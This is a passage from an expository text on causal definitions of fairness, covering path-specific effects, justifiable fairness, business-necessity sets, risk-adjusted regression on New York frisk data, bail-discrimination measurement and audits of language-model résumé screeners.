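| Through education only | 1 × $2,000 = $2,000 |
| Through education, then employment | 1 × 2 × $500 = $1,000 |
| Through employment only | 3 × $500 = $1,500 |
| Total | $5,500 |

Employment transmits $2,500 of the gap, of which the analyst accepts $1,000 and rejects $1,500. The analyst can separate these amounts by labeling education but not by labeling employment. Kilbertus and colleagues accept a path if any variable on it is resolving, so if only education is resolving, the analyst accepts $3,000 of the gap and rejects $2,500.

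This solution is not always available. Suppose the education is training that the employer provides but has kept women out of, while women who work shorter hours do so by choice. Reviewers might then accept only the $1,500 that comes through employment alone. No set of labels gives that result, because labeling employment as permitted also permits the path that starts with the unequal training. Reviewers could accept or reject the three indirect paths in eight combinations, but labels on education and employment can express only four of these combinations.

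### Direct, indirect and path-specific effects

Multiplying the numbers along a path works only when influences simply add up. A more general definition asks what would happen if the protected attribute changed along some paths and stayed the same along others. Let W be a mediator, and let W(0) be the value it would take for a given person if A were 0. Then Ŷ(1, W(0)) is the decision that person would get if A were 1 but the mediator kept the value it would have had under A = 0. The *natural direct effect* and *natural indirect effect* are

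direct effect = E[Ŷ(1, W(0))] − E[Ŷ(0, W(0))]

indirect effect = E[Ŷ(0, W(1))] − E[Ŷ(0, W(0))]

where E is the average over the population. The effects are "natural" because each person's mediator takes the value it would naturally have had, not one that the analyst picks for everybody.

These averages involve combinations that never occur, such as a man with the department he would have chosen as a woman. An analyst can still compute them from ordinary data if there are no hidden common causes. With C for recorded background variables such as age, the formula that Berarducci, Rossetto and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting*, give for the direct effect is

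direct effect = Σ over c and w of [P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, c, w) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, c, w)] × P(w | A = 0, c) × P(c)

The expression in square brackets is the gap between the groups within a stratum, as in conditional parity. The formula averages these gaps, weighting each value of the mediator by its probability in group 0.

The size of the direct effect depends on which group's application pattern is used to calculate it. In the earlier university example, where department 1 admitted 60% of men and 50% of women, the direct effect is 2 points if everyone applies to departments in the same proportions as women and 8 points if everyone applies in the same proportions as men. The unexplained gap took the same two values, depending on whether the men's or the women's admission rate was treated as fair. Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders's figure of 5 points is the average of the two.

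Direct and indirect effects also need not add up to the total gap, which was 26 points. If women applied where men do but committees still treated them as women, their rate would rise by 18 points. Adding the direct effect of 2 points gives only 20. The sum falls short because being a man helps only in department 1, so the size of the direct effect depends on how many people apply there. The two effects do add up to 26 if the analyst measures the indirect effect with committees treating women as men, which gives 24 points.

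A *path-specific effect* extends the idea to any chosen set of paths. In the salary example, let D be education, M employment and Y salary. The effect along both paths that start with education is

E[Y(0, D(1), M(0, D(1)))] − E[Y(0, D(0), M(0, D(0)))]

Sex stays at 0 in its direct effects on employment and salary, while education takes the value it would have if sex were 1, and this change affects both. With the invented figures, the effect is $3,000.

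Zhang, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care*, used such an effect to study pulse oximeters, which tend to overestimate blood oxygen in dark-skinned patients, an error that can delay treatment. In two large sets of intensive-care records, they separated the effect of race that runs through oxygen readings from the effect that runs through patients' other measurements. Contrary to earlier work, they found that the readings had minimal impact on how often patients received invasive ventilation. The readings had a larger impact on how long ventilation lasted, but its size differed between the two data sets.

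### When data cannot separate the paths

Suppose an analyst of the salary data permits employment but not education. The path from education through employment is then acceptable, while the path from education straight to salary is not. To compute the accepted effect, the analyst needs

E[Y(0, D(0), M(1, D(1)))]

Here each person's education must have one value where it affects salary and another where it affects employment. The records show how much education men and women have, but not how much a particular woman would have had as a man, so they don't show how the two values are related. In the invented example this makes no difference, because a year of education has the same effect on everyone. When that effect varies between people, two models can fit the data equally well but give different sizes for the effect being measured.

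Okanović and colleagues give a condition that avoids the problem. If the permitted set includes a variable, it must also include every direct cause of that variable that the protected attribute affects. Education alone meets the condition, but employment alone does not. When the condition fails, they assume that people would keep their rank if their protected attribute were different, so a woman with more education than 70% of comparable women would, as a man, have had more education than 70% of comparable men. Observational data cannot confirm this assumption.

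An analyst also has to decide which variables are mediators and which are confounders. Berarducci and colleagues, who built a tool that automates such analyses, twice decomposed the relationship between gender and low income in the Adult census data. In one analysis, they treated education as a confounder and weekly hours as a mediator, and attributed about 16 points of the roughly 19-point gap to a direct effect of gender. In the other, they treated native country and "relationship" as confounders, and hours and occupation as mediators. They found that 97% of the roughly 17-point gap was spurious and concluded that there was no substantial discrimination.

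The second conclusion is doubtful. Practically all of the spurious part comes from "relationship", which the model treats as a confounder, meaning a variable that gender does not affect. But gender partly determines whether a married person is recorded as a husband or a wife. The tool's arithmetic would have been correct whether the graph showed "relationship" as a confounder or as an effect of gender.

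### Forbidding some of the paths

In 2018, Nabi and Shpitser proposed that the analyst name the forbidden paths, then fit a predictive model to the data as well as possible while keeping the average effect along those paths at zero or within a tolerance. Chiappa's *path-specific counterfactual fairness*, from 2019, applies the idea to individuals. Under this definition, a decision is fair if the person would have received the same one had their protected attribute been different along the forbidden paths only. Ordinary counterfactual fairness changes the attribute along every path, so it does not allow for permitted paths.

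Zhang and Bareinboim's work of 2018 helps an auditor to diagnose a gap before anyone tries to remove it. They split the difference between two groups' rates into direct, indirect and spurious parts:

total gap = direct part + indirect part + spurious part

The spurious part comes from background variables that correlate with the protected attribute but are not caused by it. If one racial group is younger on average and young people reoffend more often, age contributes to the spurious part. The three parts add up exactly because the formula measures the indirect effect from the other group's starting point, as in the university example.

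### Setting variables instead of observing them

Path-specific methods need more knowledge of the causal graph than most analysts have. Salimi, Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *Interventional Fairness*, call them often impractical for this reason. They ask the user only to sort variables into *admissible* ones, which are permitted variables under another name, and inadmissible ones. Their definition then compares groups after someone sets the variables by intervention. A decision is fair with respect to a set of variables K if, for every combination of values k,

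P(Ŷ = 1 | do(A = 0), do(K = k)) = P(Ŷ = 1 | do(A = 1), do(K = k))

*Interventional fairness* requires this for every K. Salimi and colleagues consider that too restrictive in practice, so they also define *justifiable fairness*, which has the same requirement but only for every K that contains all the admissible variables.

They illustrate the difference from conditional parity with a college where department is admissible:

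| | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Department A | 10 of 10 (100%) | 40 of 50 (80%) |
| Department B | 40 of 90 (44%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |
| Both | 50 of 100 (50%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |

Both departments admit women at a lower rate than men, so the college violates conditional parity given department. Yet each department admits everyone who is qualified. Half of each sex is qualified, but every man who applies to department A is qualified. If someone assigned all applicants to department A, it would admit half the men and half the women, so the college satisfies justifiable fairness. Kruskal's objection applies again here, with qualifications as the common cause.

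Justifiable fairness is closer to the absence of unresolved discrimination. Salimi and colleagues prove that it holds whenever every directed path from the protected attribute to the decision passes through an admissible variable, the same condition that Kilbertus and colleagues use. The converse requires the data distribution to be faithful to the causal graph. For example, the committee that tosses a coin to decide which sex to admit satisfies justifiable fairness if nobody records the result, even though a direct arrow runs from sex to admission.

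Some cases of cancellation still violate justifiable fairness, though. In the language-test example, the corrected score satisfies conditional parity given the language result but fails justifiable fairness, because setting both the language result and the interview rating reveals the half-point that the employer subtracts from native-born applicants' scores.

Salimi and colleagues apply the definition without a causal graph by using a stricter condition. A classifier that closely reproduces its training data is justifiably fair if the outcome in those data is independent of the inadmissible variables given the admissible ones. Their system, Capuchin, inserts and deletes records until this independence holds. On the Adult data, one version removed almost half of the measured discrimination and lowered accuracy by only 1%.

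The stricter condition can conflict with the purpose of the definition. In the college above, qualifications determine who gets in, so admission is not independent of them given department. Unless the user also labels qualifications as admissible, Capuchin would repair the records of a college that already satisfies justifiable fairness. Salimi and colleagues treat the labels as part of the user's input, so an incomplete list is the user's mistake, but a user who doesn't know the graph may not notice the omission.

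### The business-necessity set

In all these methods, an effect along a permitted path can be as large as the decision-maker likes. Plečko and Bareinboim, in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2024), propose a limit. They use the *standard fairness model*, a simplified graph that sorts variables into the protected attribute, background variables that it does not affect, mediators that it may affect, the true outcome and the prediction. It assumes that hidden common causes do not link these groups, apart from the association between the protected attribute and the background variables. The user then lists which of the direct, indirect and spurious effects are permitted. This list is the *business-necessity set*, named after a defence in American discrimination law. The prediction has to meet two requirements:

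- An effect outside the set must be zero.
- An effect inside the set must be as large for the prediction as it is for the true outcome.

Suppose an employer is allowed to consider language skills, and these account for a 5-point difference between two groups in the share who do the job well. The employer is still not allowed to use a prediction in which language skills account for a 15-point difference.

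Plečko and Bareinboim use the set to connect two criteria that usually exclude each other. One is demographic parity, which they call statistical parity. The other is *predictive parity*, which requires that people with the same prediction have the same rate of true outcomes in both groups:

P(Y = 1 | A = 0, Ŷ = ŷ) = P(Y = 1 | A = 1, Ŷ = ŷ)

Conditional parity can compare true outcomes among people with the same prediction, for example by requiring that black and white defendants with the same risk score reoffend at the same rate. If each score were also equally common in both groups, the groups' overall reoffending rates would have to be equal. When those rates differ, no prediction can satisfy both criteria.

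If the business-necessity set is empty, all three effects on the prediction must be zero. The total gap is their sum, so it is also zero, which is demographic parity. If the set contains everything, the prediction must reproduce every difference that the protected attribute and the background variables produce in the outcome. The most accurate prediction from all the variables meets this requirement, and Plečko and Bareinboim prove that it also satisfies predictive parity. Sets between these extremes give a range of intermediate criteria.

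They explain the full set by splitting a violation of predictive parity into two terms. Take people from two groups who have the same predicted salary. Belonging to the favoured group raises salaries, so for the predictions to be equal, its members must have lower prospects for other reasons. The two terms, the effect of the group and the difference in those other reasons, therefore have opposite signs. In a linear model with the best possible prediction, they cancel.

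The link between the full set and predictive parity is weaker for suboptimal predictions. Suppose 40% of one group and 60% of the other reoffend, group membership has only a direct effect, and a court flags 40% of the first group and 60% of the second by lottery. Group membership then has the same effect on the prediction as on the outcome, so the lottery passes with a full set. But because the lottery is uninformative about who within each group will reoffend, 40% of the flagged people in the first group reoffend and 60% in the second, which violates predictive parity.

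Plečko and Bareinboim tested the method on the COMPAS data. They imagined a court that permits differences due to age and gender but forbids direct effects of race and its effects through juvenile offences, prior offences and the degree of the charge. The figures below are contributions, in percentage points, to the gap between non-white and white defendants. A positive number means a higher rate for non-white defendants. The last column is the sum of the others.

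| | Direct | Indirect | Spurious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded reoffending | −0.08 | 5.06 | 3.17 | 8.15 |
| COMPAS predictions | 6 | 7.73 | 3.75 | 17.48 |
| Adjusted predictions | −0.72 | 0.25 | 2.75 | 2.28 |

COMPAS fails on the direct and indirect effects. It passes on the spurious effect, which does not differ significantly between its predictions and reoffending. The adjusted predictions that Plečko and Bareinboim built for this set pass on all three.

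The table also shows what would change if the court added an effect to the set. If the court permitted the whole indirect effect, COMPAS would have to match 5.06 points instead of zero, and only the excess of 2.67 points would count against it. Permitting the direct effect would hardly help COMPAS, because the target would still be almost zero. The verdict on the direct effect therefore does not depend on the set, but it does depend on the causal graph, because a missing mediator or a hidden common cause could appear as a direct effect.

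They also built predictions for four sets of permitted variables: none, the background variables, the mediators, and both. The demographic gap was smallest and the violation of predictive parity largest when no variables were permitted, and the reverse was true when both kinds were. The other two sets fell in between, and permitting the background variables made little difference.

The procedure takes the business-necessity set as an input, which Plečko and Bareinboim expect social consensus and legal requirements to determine. They call the set in their court example arbitrary. Their second requirement also makes the recorded outcome the standard for permitted effects. If police arrest non-white people more readily for the same conduct, recorded reoffending includes that difference, and a prediction has to reproduce it along any path the court permits.

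The three-part division is also coarse. A court that wanted to permit prior adult offences but not juvenile ones would need a more detailed graph. The method extends to individual paths, but their number grows quickly. If each mediator affects all later ones, two mediators give four directed paths, as in the salary example, and ten give 1,024.

### Auditing résumé screeners

Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, split the indirect effect into two paths to audit language models that score job applicants. They count education and years of experience as qualifications, and name and state of residence as demographic proxies. They call the path through qualifications *business necessity* and the path through proxies *redlining*, after the practice of refusing services to minority neighbourhoods.

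Real résumés rarely come with reliable data on race or gender, so Yu and colleagues generated 60,884 synthetic ones for nurses, teachers, software developers, accountants and construction labourers. They drew gender, race, age, state and education from a large American census survey, estimated experience from a survey of work histories, and sampled names from official records. They turned each profile into a résumé by fixed rules. Earlier audits usually swapped the name on an otherwise identical résumé, which breaks the correlation between gender or race and qualifications. An auditor needs that correlation to measure any effect of gender or race that passes through qualifications.

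Yu and colleagues had models score résumés from 0 to 100. They tested text résumés, images of résumés, and images with a synthetic photograph, using four models for text and four for images. With five jobs, three formats and two protected attributes, this made 120 cases. Qualifications and proxies may interact, so the effect of changing one can depend on whether the other has already changed. Yu and colleagues therefore computed the effect in both orders and averaged the results.

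When OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored software developers, being male rather than female lowered the average score by 0.03 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. For men, qualifications (education and experience) added 1.63 points, proxies (name and state) subtracted 0.78, and the direct effect subtracted 0.88. An audit of average scores alone would have missed these larger effects because they nearly cancelled out. Of the 120 cases, 53 had significant effects through both qualifications and proxies. Qualifications were the only significant path in six cases, and proxies were the only one in another six.

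In 49 of the 80 cases without a photograph, Yu and colleagues found a significant direct effect of gender or race, although no résumé stated either. They conclude that models infer these traits from other details, such as names, and use them directly. But if a model infers gender or race from a name, the effect passes through the name, so by their own definitions it belongs to the proxy path. None of the rules they describe for writing the résumés uses gender or race itself, so there is little reason to expect a direct effect.

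The way they estimated the effects may partly explain this. To keep the estimates stable, they reduced first names to a few categories, such as typically male, typically female or neutral, and states to four regions. Anything a model learned from the exact name could then appear as a direct effect. The division between permitted and forbidden paths therefore depends on how finely an auditor measures each variable, as well as on its label.

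Yu and colleagues drew the division themselves, with American employment law in mind. They call it "one plausible operationalization" and say that others may group the variables differently. Moving a variable from one list to the other leaves the total, direct and indirect effects unchanged and alters only how the indirect effect is split. For example, an auditor might count state as a qualification for nurses, who need a licence valid where they work. The published results combine name and state, so they do not show how much moving state would change the split.

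An auditor who thinks that gaps in education and experience reflect earlier discrimination might treat both qualifications as forbidden too. In the results for GPT-4o-mini and software developers, this would change the forbidden indirect effect from 0.78 points in women's favour to 0.85 points in men's favour, even though the scores would be the same.

### Letting the user choose

Okanović and colleagues leave the division to the person who uses their system, Causally Fair Generation. It is for requests in which a language model writes about people, such as invented applicant profiles for testing an employment service. The system works in five steps:

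1. A language model identifies the variables in the request, such as age, sex, education, employment and salary.
2. The system estimates from survey data how these variables go together in the population.
3. It takes a causal graph from a library or asks a language model to propose one.
4. The user chooses which of the direct, indirect and spurious effects to remove, and which variables to exempt. The system adjusts the population data accordingly.
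5. It draws a record from the adjusted data and instructs a language model to write a story with exactly those values.

The language model therefore writes the text but does not supply the facts that could carry a disparity. The method requires suitable population data, but it works with any model, including one whose internals the user cannot access.

Okanović and colleagues tested four open models on three American surveys and on an artificial population whose equations they knew. When they removed all effects, with no variable exempt, the average gap in the final outcomes fell from 6.56 to 0.54 percentage points. In the artificial population, women were originally 9.27 points more likely than men to earn less than $50,000. When the researchers exempted education and removed everything else, a gap of 4.15 points remained. If the user chose not to exempt education, the target would therefore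 fall from about four points to zero.

One result suggests that the removal did not fully work. When the user asked to remove only indirect effects, again with education exempt, the indirect effect rose from 6.96 points to 7.26. It should have shrunk, because the path through employment alone also lowers women's salaries in the artificial population. Okanović and colleagues attribute the remaining effect to the exemption, but they acknowledge that their measure cannot separate exempt influences from ones the system failed to remove.

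The system adjusts paths, but the user labels variables. As with resolving variables, a path is exempt if it contains at least one exempt variable. A user therefore cannot accept the influence through employment alone while rejecting the influence of unequal training on employment. The user can choose different exemptions for employment and for salary, but this does not separate two paths that reach salary through the same variable.

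The user's choice also depends on a graph that may come from a language model. Okanović and colleagues asked five models to separate background variables from later ones and put the later ones in causal order. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, matched the reference graph in 51 of 60 trials, and some of its mismatches were reasonable alternatives. In a content-moderation example where the protected attribute was the author's language, the reference graph made message content an effect of language. Astra treated content as a background variable in three of five trials, which is plausible if "content" means the topic and not the wording. Exemptions apply only to directed paths that start from the protected attribute, so exempting message content would permit its influence under the reference graph but have no effect under Astra's.

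## Choosing variables by their relevance to the purpose of the decision

Every method described so far needs someone to supply a list of permitted variables or paths. The strongest candidate for a rule to produce that list allows a comparison to hold a variable fixed only to the extent that the variable predicts success at the decision's purpose. For a bank choosing borrowers, that purpose is to get its money back, and for an employer promoting people, it is to get the work done well.

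### The diploma at Duke Power

The Duke Power Company once required a high school diploma for promotion, which left few of its black employees eligible. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the US Supreme Court held that the requirement was discriminatory, regardless of the company's motive, because a diploma had little to do with how well people did the jobs.

*Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2019) quotes the legal scholar Ian Ayres on what an ordinary regression would have shown in this case. If a researcher had compared the company's hiring rates for black and white applicants while controlling for whether each applicant had a diploma, the racial gap would probably have shrunk, but the diploma requirement would still have excluded black applicants.

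Suppose 60% of a company's white employees and 20% of its black employees have diplomas, and diplomas are unrelated to ability. The company promotes half of the diploma holders in each group and nobody else, so it promotes 30% of its white employees and 10% of its black employees. The gap in promotion rates is zero when we compare employees with the same diploma status, but it is still 20 points when we compare employees of equal ability.

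Ayres uses the term *included-variable bias* for the error of controlling for a factor that does not justify the decision. The better-known error is *omitted-variable bias*, which comes from failing to control for a relevant factor correlated with group membership. If loan officers look at payment histories and the researcher's data lack them, a gap in approval rates may look like discrimination when it isn't. Adding variables reduces omitted-variable bias but can increase included-variable bias, and for some variables, such as zip code, people disagree about which is the greater danger. Ayres suggested in 2010 that researchers include doubtful variables but cap their influence at a justifiable level. Jung and colleagues think such caps are hard to determine and defend one by one, so they use the outcomes of past decisions to set them.

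### Risk-adjusted regression

Their method has three steps:

1. Use everything on record to estimate how likely each person is to have the outcome that the decision is about, such as defaulting on a loan or carrying a weapon. This is the person's *risk*.
2. Compare the groups' decision rates while holding only risk fixed.
3. Work out how much unrecorded factors could change the result.

Take a police officer deciding whether to search someone for weapons. Let X be everything the officer knows apart from the person's group, and let Y(1) be 1 if a search would turn up a weapon. The person's risk is

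μ = P(Y(1) = 1 | A, X)

and the quantity to estimate is

∫ [ logit P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, μ) − logit P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, μ) ] f(μ) dμ

Here Ŷ = 1 means that the officer searches, logit(p) is the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and f(μ) describes how common each level of risk μ is in the population. The integral averages the difference between the groups at each level of risk, from 0 to 1. Raising e to the result gives an odds ratio, where 1 means no gap. Jung and colleagues approximate the integral with the group term in a logistic regression that also includes a flexible function of estimated risk.

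This is conditional parity with μ as the conditioning variable, averaged over its values. Each recorded detail, such as a diploma, affects the comparison only to the extent that it predicts risk. The method compresses dozens of variables into one number, which avoids strata with too few cases.

The first step uses the protected attribute as a predictor. Jung and colleagues defend this with the finding that women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal records. A model without sex would overstate women's risk. A court that detained women as readily as men with the same record would then appear even-handed, although it was detaining women at a lower level of risk. But including the protected attribute also means that an officer who searched one group more often only because its members were riskier on average would show no disparity, if the averages were accurate. Economists call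 this practice *statistical discrimination*. Anyone who objects to treating race as evidence would need a separate test to detect it.

The economist Gary Becker proposed an older approach that also starts from the purpose of the decision and compares how often decisions succeed for each group. If black borrowers repay more often than white borrowers, the bank may be demanding more of black applicants. Jung and colleagues show how this comparison can mislead. Suppose white applicants have either a 95% or a 50% chance of repaying, and black applicants either 99% or 50%. A bank that approves everyone with a chance above 90% applies the same standard to all, yet its black borrowers repay 99% of the time and its white borrowers 95%. The rates differ because they average over everyone the bank approved, including people far above the cut-off. Comparing people at the same level of risk avoids this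 problem.

### Frisks in New York

Police in the United States may stop a pedestrian they reasonably suspect of a crime, and may *frisk* the person (pat down their outer clothing) if they believe the person is carrying a weapon. The decision to frisk suits the method because its purpose is narrow and officers record whether they found a weapon. Jung and colleagues studied 2.2 million stops by the New York Police Department between 2008 and 2011. For each stop, the officer filled in a form with the time and place, the suspected crime, the person's age, sex and race, and the reasons for the stop, such as a "suspicious bulge" or "furtive movements".

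Officers frisked 44% of the white pedestrians they stopped, 57% of the black pedestrians and 58% of the Hispanic pedestrians. Jung and colleagues trained a model on the frisks from 2008 and 2009 to predict who would have a weapon, then used it to estimate the risk of everyone officers stopped in 2010 and 2011. The table compares each group's odds of being frisked with those of white pedestrians.

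| Held fixed | Black pedestrians | Hispanic pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | about 1.7 | about 1.7 |
| All recorded variables | about 1.2 | about 1.2 |
| Risk | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Risk and location | 2.0 | 1.6 |

Holding risk fixed widens the gap because the white pedestrians in these records were the most likely to be armed. The model estimated their average risk at 2.7%, compared with 1.5% for black and 1.7% for Hispanic pedestrians. If officers had chosen whom to frisk based on risk, they would have frisked white pedestrians more often than the others.

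Controlling for all recorded variables has the opposite effect, largely because of entries like "furtive movements", which officers recorded at different rates for different races but which are poor predictors of a weapon. Controlling for these entries hides part of the gap, just as controlling for the diploma would have done at Duke Power. Removing obvious proxies for race is not enough to prevent this, since Jung and colleagues had already left out hair and eye colour.

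They checked the method on artificial stops, generated from the real records so that race had no influence on frisks once the other recorded variables were fixed. At equal risk, the true odds ratios for being frisked were 1.6 for black and 1.7 for Hispanic pedestrians. The regression with all variables showed almost no gap, while the risk-adjusted one gave estimates very close to the true figures. The first regression correctly showed that the artificial officers ignored race, but it couldn't reveal that they relied on factors that burdened minorities without indicating weapons.

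A police chief might argue that frisking low-risk people in high-crime neighbourhoods deters others from carrying weapons. To account for this, Jung and colleagues also held fixed the precinct and the type of place, such as public housing or public transit (last row of the table). The figure for black pedestrians did not change, but the figure for Hispanic pedestrians fell from 1.9 to 1.6. Whether 1.9 or 1.6 is the better measure depends on whether deterrence counts as part of the purpose of a frisk. Jung and colleagues also warn that location is only loosely related to the value of a frisk, so holding it fixed can reintroduce included-variable bias.

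### What the officers did not write down

The risk estimates assume that, among people with the same recorded details, those officers frisked were as likely to be armed as those they didn't frisk. This is doubtful, because an officer may have frisked someone over a suspicious answer that wasn't recorded on the form.

The third step is therefore to assume an unrecorded trait, such as giving suspicious answers, that raises both the chance of a frisk and the chance of having a weapon. Suppose half of the people with the same recorded details have this trait, officers frisk half of the group, and the trait triples the odds of a frisk. Officers then frisk about 63% of those with the trait and 37% of those without it, which averages to 50%. Because the trait is more common among the people they frisk, the rate of weapons found on them overstates the rate among those they don't frisk.

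By similar reasoning, Jung and colleagues recalculate everyone's risk for any assumed strength and frequency of the trait. They let it multiply the odds of a frisk and the odds of a weapon by any factor from one to three, and let it have any frequency in each racial group. Black and Hispanic pedestrians still faced higher odds of a frisk than white pedestrians of equal risk, whether or not location was also held fixed.

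They chose the limit of three by deleting 20 variables about the circumstances of the stop from their artificial data. With that limit, the range of estimates easily covered the true values. But deleting the variables had barely changed the estimates, because many of those variables were rare or only weakly related to risk. This suggests that the limit is generous for the kind of variable recorded on the form, but things an officer notices that the form has no box for could predict risk better.

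### When the gap changes direction

Officers frisked black and Hispanic pedestrians more often than white pedestrians at every level of risk, so the direction of those gaps does not depend on how one averages across risk levels. The direction of the gap between black and Hispanic pedestrians does depend on the averaging, because officers frisked Hispanic pedestrians more often among low-risk people and black pedestrians more often among high-risk people.

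Suppose the difference is six percentage points, to the disadvantage of Hispanic pedestrians among low-risk people and of black pedestrians among high-risk people. If 70% of the people stopped are low-risk, the average gap is 2.4 points to the disadvantage of Hispanic pedestrians (0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 6). If 30% are low-risk, it is 2.4 points to the disadvantage of black pedestrians. Jung and colleagues add that if most Hispanic pedestrians were low-risk and most black pedestrians high-risk, majorities of both groups could complain that officers treated them more harshly than equally risky members of the other group. Choosing risk as the conditioning variable therefore does not always determine which group is worse off.

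The curves also show that officers hardly responded to risk, frisking even the lowest-risk people more than 40% of the time. By frisking only people with a high probability of carrying a weapon, they could have found as many weapons with far fewer frisks, and the largest reduction would have been for minorities. A department that frisked half of all pedestrians by lottery would still have passed the risk-adjusted test perfectly, because the test measures whether people of equal risk are frisked at equal rates, not how well the frisks serve their purpose.

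### Outcomes that nobody sees

Bail judges have the same problem as banks and police officers, because nobody learns whether a defendant detained before trial would have missed court or been arrested again. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) avoid assuming that the records contain everything relevant. They rely on New York City assigning judges to cases almost at random, so that every judge sees a similar mix of defendants.

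If a judge released nearly everyone, the share of that judge's defendants who missed court or were rearrested would be close to the share of all defendants who would do so if released. No such judge exists, but some come fairly close, and Arnold and colleagues extrapolate from them to estimate the average risk in each racial group. They need only these two averages. The following figures are invented.

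| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Cases before one judge | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would commit misconduct if free (estimated from lenient judges) | 300 | 400 |
| Judge releases | 810 | 710 |
| Commit misconduct after release | 180 | 200 |
| Release rate among those who would commit misconduct | 180/300 = 60% | 200/400 = 50% |
| Release rate among those who would not | 630/700 = 90% | 510/600 = 85% |

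The overall gap is 10 points. Comparing defendants with the same *misconduct potential*, meaning what they would actually do if released, gives a gap of 10 points among those who would commit misconduct and 5 points among those who would not. Since 35% of all defendants would commit misconduct, the weighted average of these two gaps is 6.75 points. The remaining 3.25 points of the overall gap come from the difference in average risk between the groups.

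In the real data, which come from arraignments between 2008 and 2013, judges released white defendants at a rate 6.8 percentage points higher than black defendants. Arnold and colleagues' most conservative estimate is that 4.2 points of this gap remained among defendants with the same misconduct potential. When they also controlled for details such as criminal history and type of crime, the gap shrank to 3.5 points, and they attribute this drop to included-variable bias. The results depend on the extrapolation, but the main finding held under several extrapolation methods.

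Arnold and colleagues hold fixed what a defendant would do, while Jung and colleagues hold fixed the defendant's estimated risk. The disabled-driver example shows that the two measures can conflict. The insurer that flagged all poor drivers treated drivers of equal risk identically, so it would pass Jung and colleagues' risk-adjusted test. But among drivers who had no accident, it flagged a larger share of disabled drivers than of others, which would count as a disparity under Arnold and colleagues' measure. That measure would also show a disparity in the decisions of a judge who predicts misconduct accurately from criminal records without considering race, if police discrimination has given black defendants longer records than equally dangerous white defendants.

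Both measures follow from the idea that only the purpose of the decision matters. They differ on who should bear the consequences of imperfect prediction. Jung and colleagues' measure lets a decision-maker rely on the best available forecast, even if it is less reliable for one group. Arnold and colleagues' measure still counts a gap against the decision when the gap arises from the evidence itself.

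### People missing from the records

Random assignment helps with defendants who reach a judge, but police records contain only people whom officers chose to stop. *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* (Knox, Lowe and Mummolo, 2020) shows that if officers discriminate when choosing whom to investigate, estimates of discrimination from such records are biased, even when they are meant to describe only the people in the records.

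Suppose officers watch 1,000 white and 1,000 black pedestrians. In each group, 100 people behave very suspiciously and 300 slightly suspiciously. Officers stop only the first kind of white pedestrian but both kinds of black pedestrian:

| | White stops | White frisks | Black stops | Black frisks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very suspicious | 100 | 60 | 100 | 70 |
| Slightly suspicious | 0 | 0 | 300 | 90 |
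| Total | 100 | 60 (60%) | 400 | 160 (40%) |

Officers appear harder on white pedestrians when the records omit how suspicious people were. With that information, an analyst can compare very suspicious black and white pedestrians and find a 10-point gap. But this comparison leaves out the 300 slightly suspicious black pedestrians, who have no white counterparts in the records. The 90 frisks among them would not have happened if officers had applied the same standard to everyone. Knox and colleagues warn that the usual estimate can be far too low or miss discrimination entirely, and they derive upper and lower limits on the true effect.

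Jung and colleagues studied the decision to frisk and did not claim to measure the decision to stop. Their figures suggest that officers stopped black and Hispanic pedestrians on weaker evidence, since weapon rates were lower in those groups. The odds ratio of 2.0 therefore compares only people who had already been stopped, and that selection probably disadvantaged black pedestrians.

### The wrong target

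People can also disagree about the purpose of the decision. In most American states, a bail judge weighs both the risk that a defendant will miss court and the risk of a new crime. New York tells its judges to consider only the first. Two defendants who are equally likely to appear in court may differ in how likely they are to reoffend, so a critic who matches defendants only on the first risk will make different comparisons from one who matches them on both. Arnold and colleagues count both kinds of misconduct in their main analysis and separately check a definition limited to missed court appearances.

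Even when people agree on a decision's purpose, they need a measurable outcome to represent it. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined an algorithm that American health systems used to select patients for extra care. The aim was to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the algorithm predicted the cost of each patient's care. Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score, because the health system spent less on them than on white patients with the same needs.

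The algorithm's predictions of cost were about equally accurate for both groups. A risk-adjusted regression with cost as the outcome would therefore have shown little disparity, while one with illness as the outcome would have shown a large one. To detect this, an auditor needed a measure of health separate from the cost data, and had to judge that the programme existed to treat illness rather than to control spending.

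Rearrests in a bail study, like recorded reoffending in the COMPAS data, partly reflect whom the police choose to arrest. Arnold and colleagues accept that over-policing of black neighbourhoods may account for part of the difference in measured risk. They hold this difference fixed to isolate the judges' contribution, so a finding of no disparity would mean that the judges did not add to it, but would not rule out discrimination by the police or elsewhere in the system.

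### Making the bank argue its case

A regulator could require an organisation to justify its variables in advance, instead of relying on an auditor's regression to determine how much each one counts. Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *On Testing for Discrimination Using Causal Models*, describe such a procedure for a bank that uses a computer to make lending decisions. The regulator names the sensitive attributes. The bank discloses its inputs and how it computes them, and asks the regulator to treat some of them as *allowed variables*, another name for permitted variables.

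Chockler and Halpern believe that a variable must meet certain conditions before a regulator allows it, but they spell out only one. The bank must show that "business necessity" justifies the variable, and must collect data to support this. For example, a bank might argue that without salary its loan decisions would be so bad that it would stop lending. Chockler and Halpern do not say how strong the evidence has to be, and they expect the regulator's choices to lead to lawsuits.

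The bank's system then has to pass two checks. The first is for proxies among the inputs that the regulator has not allowed. Let A be any set of sensitive attributes, Z any set of allowed inputs and W any set of disallowed ones. For all values a, z and w shared by enough applicants to test,

| P(A = a | Z = z) − P(A = a | W = w, Z = z) | / sd(A) < ε

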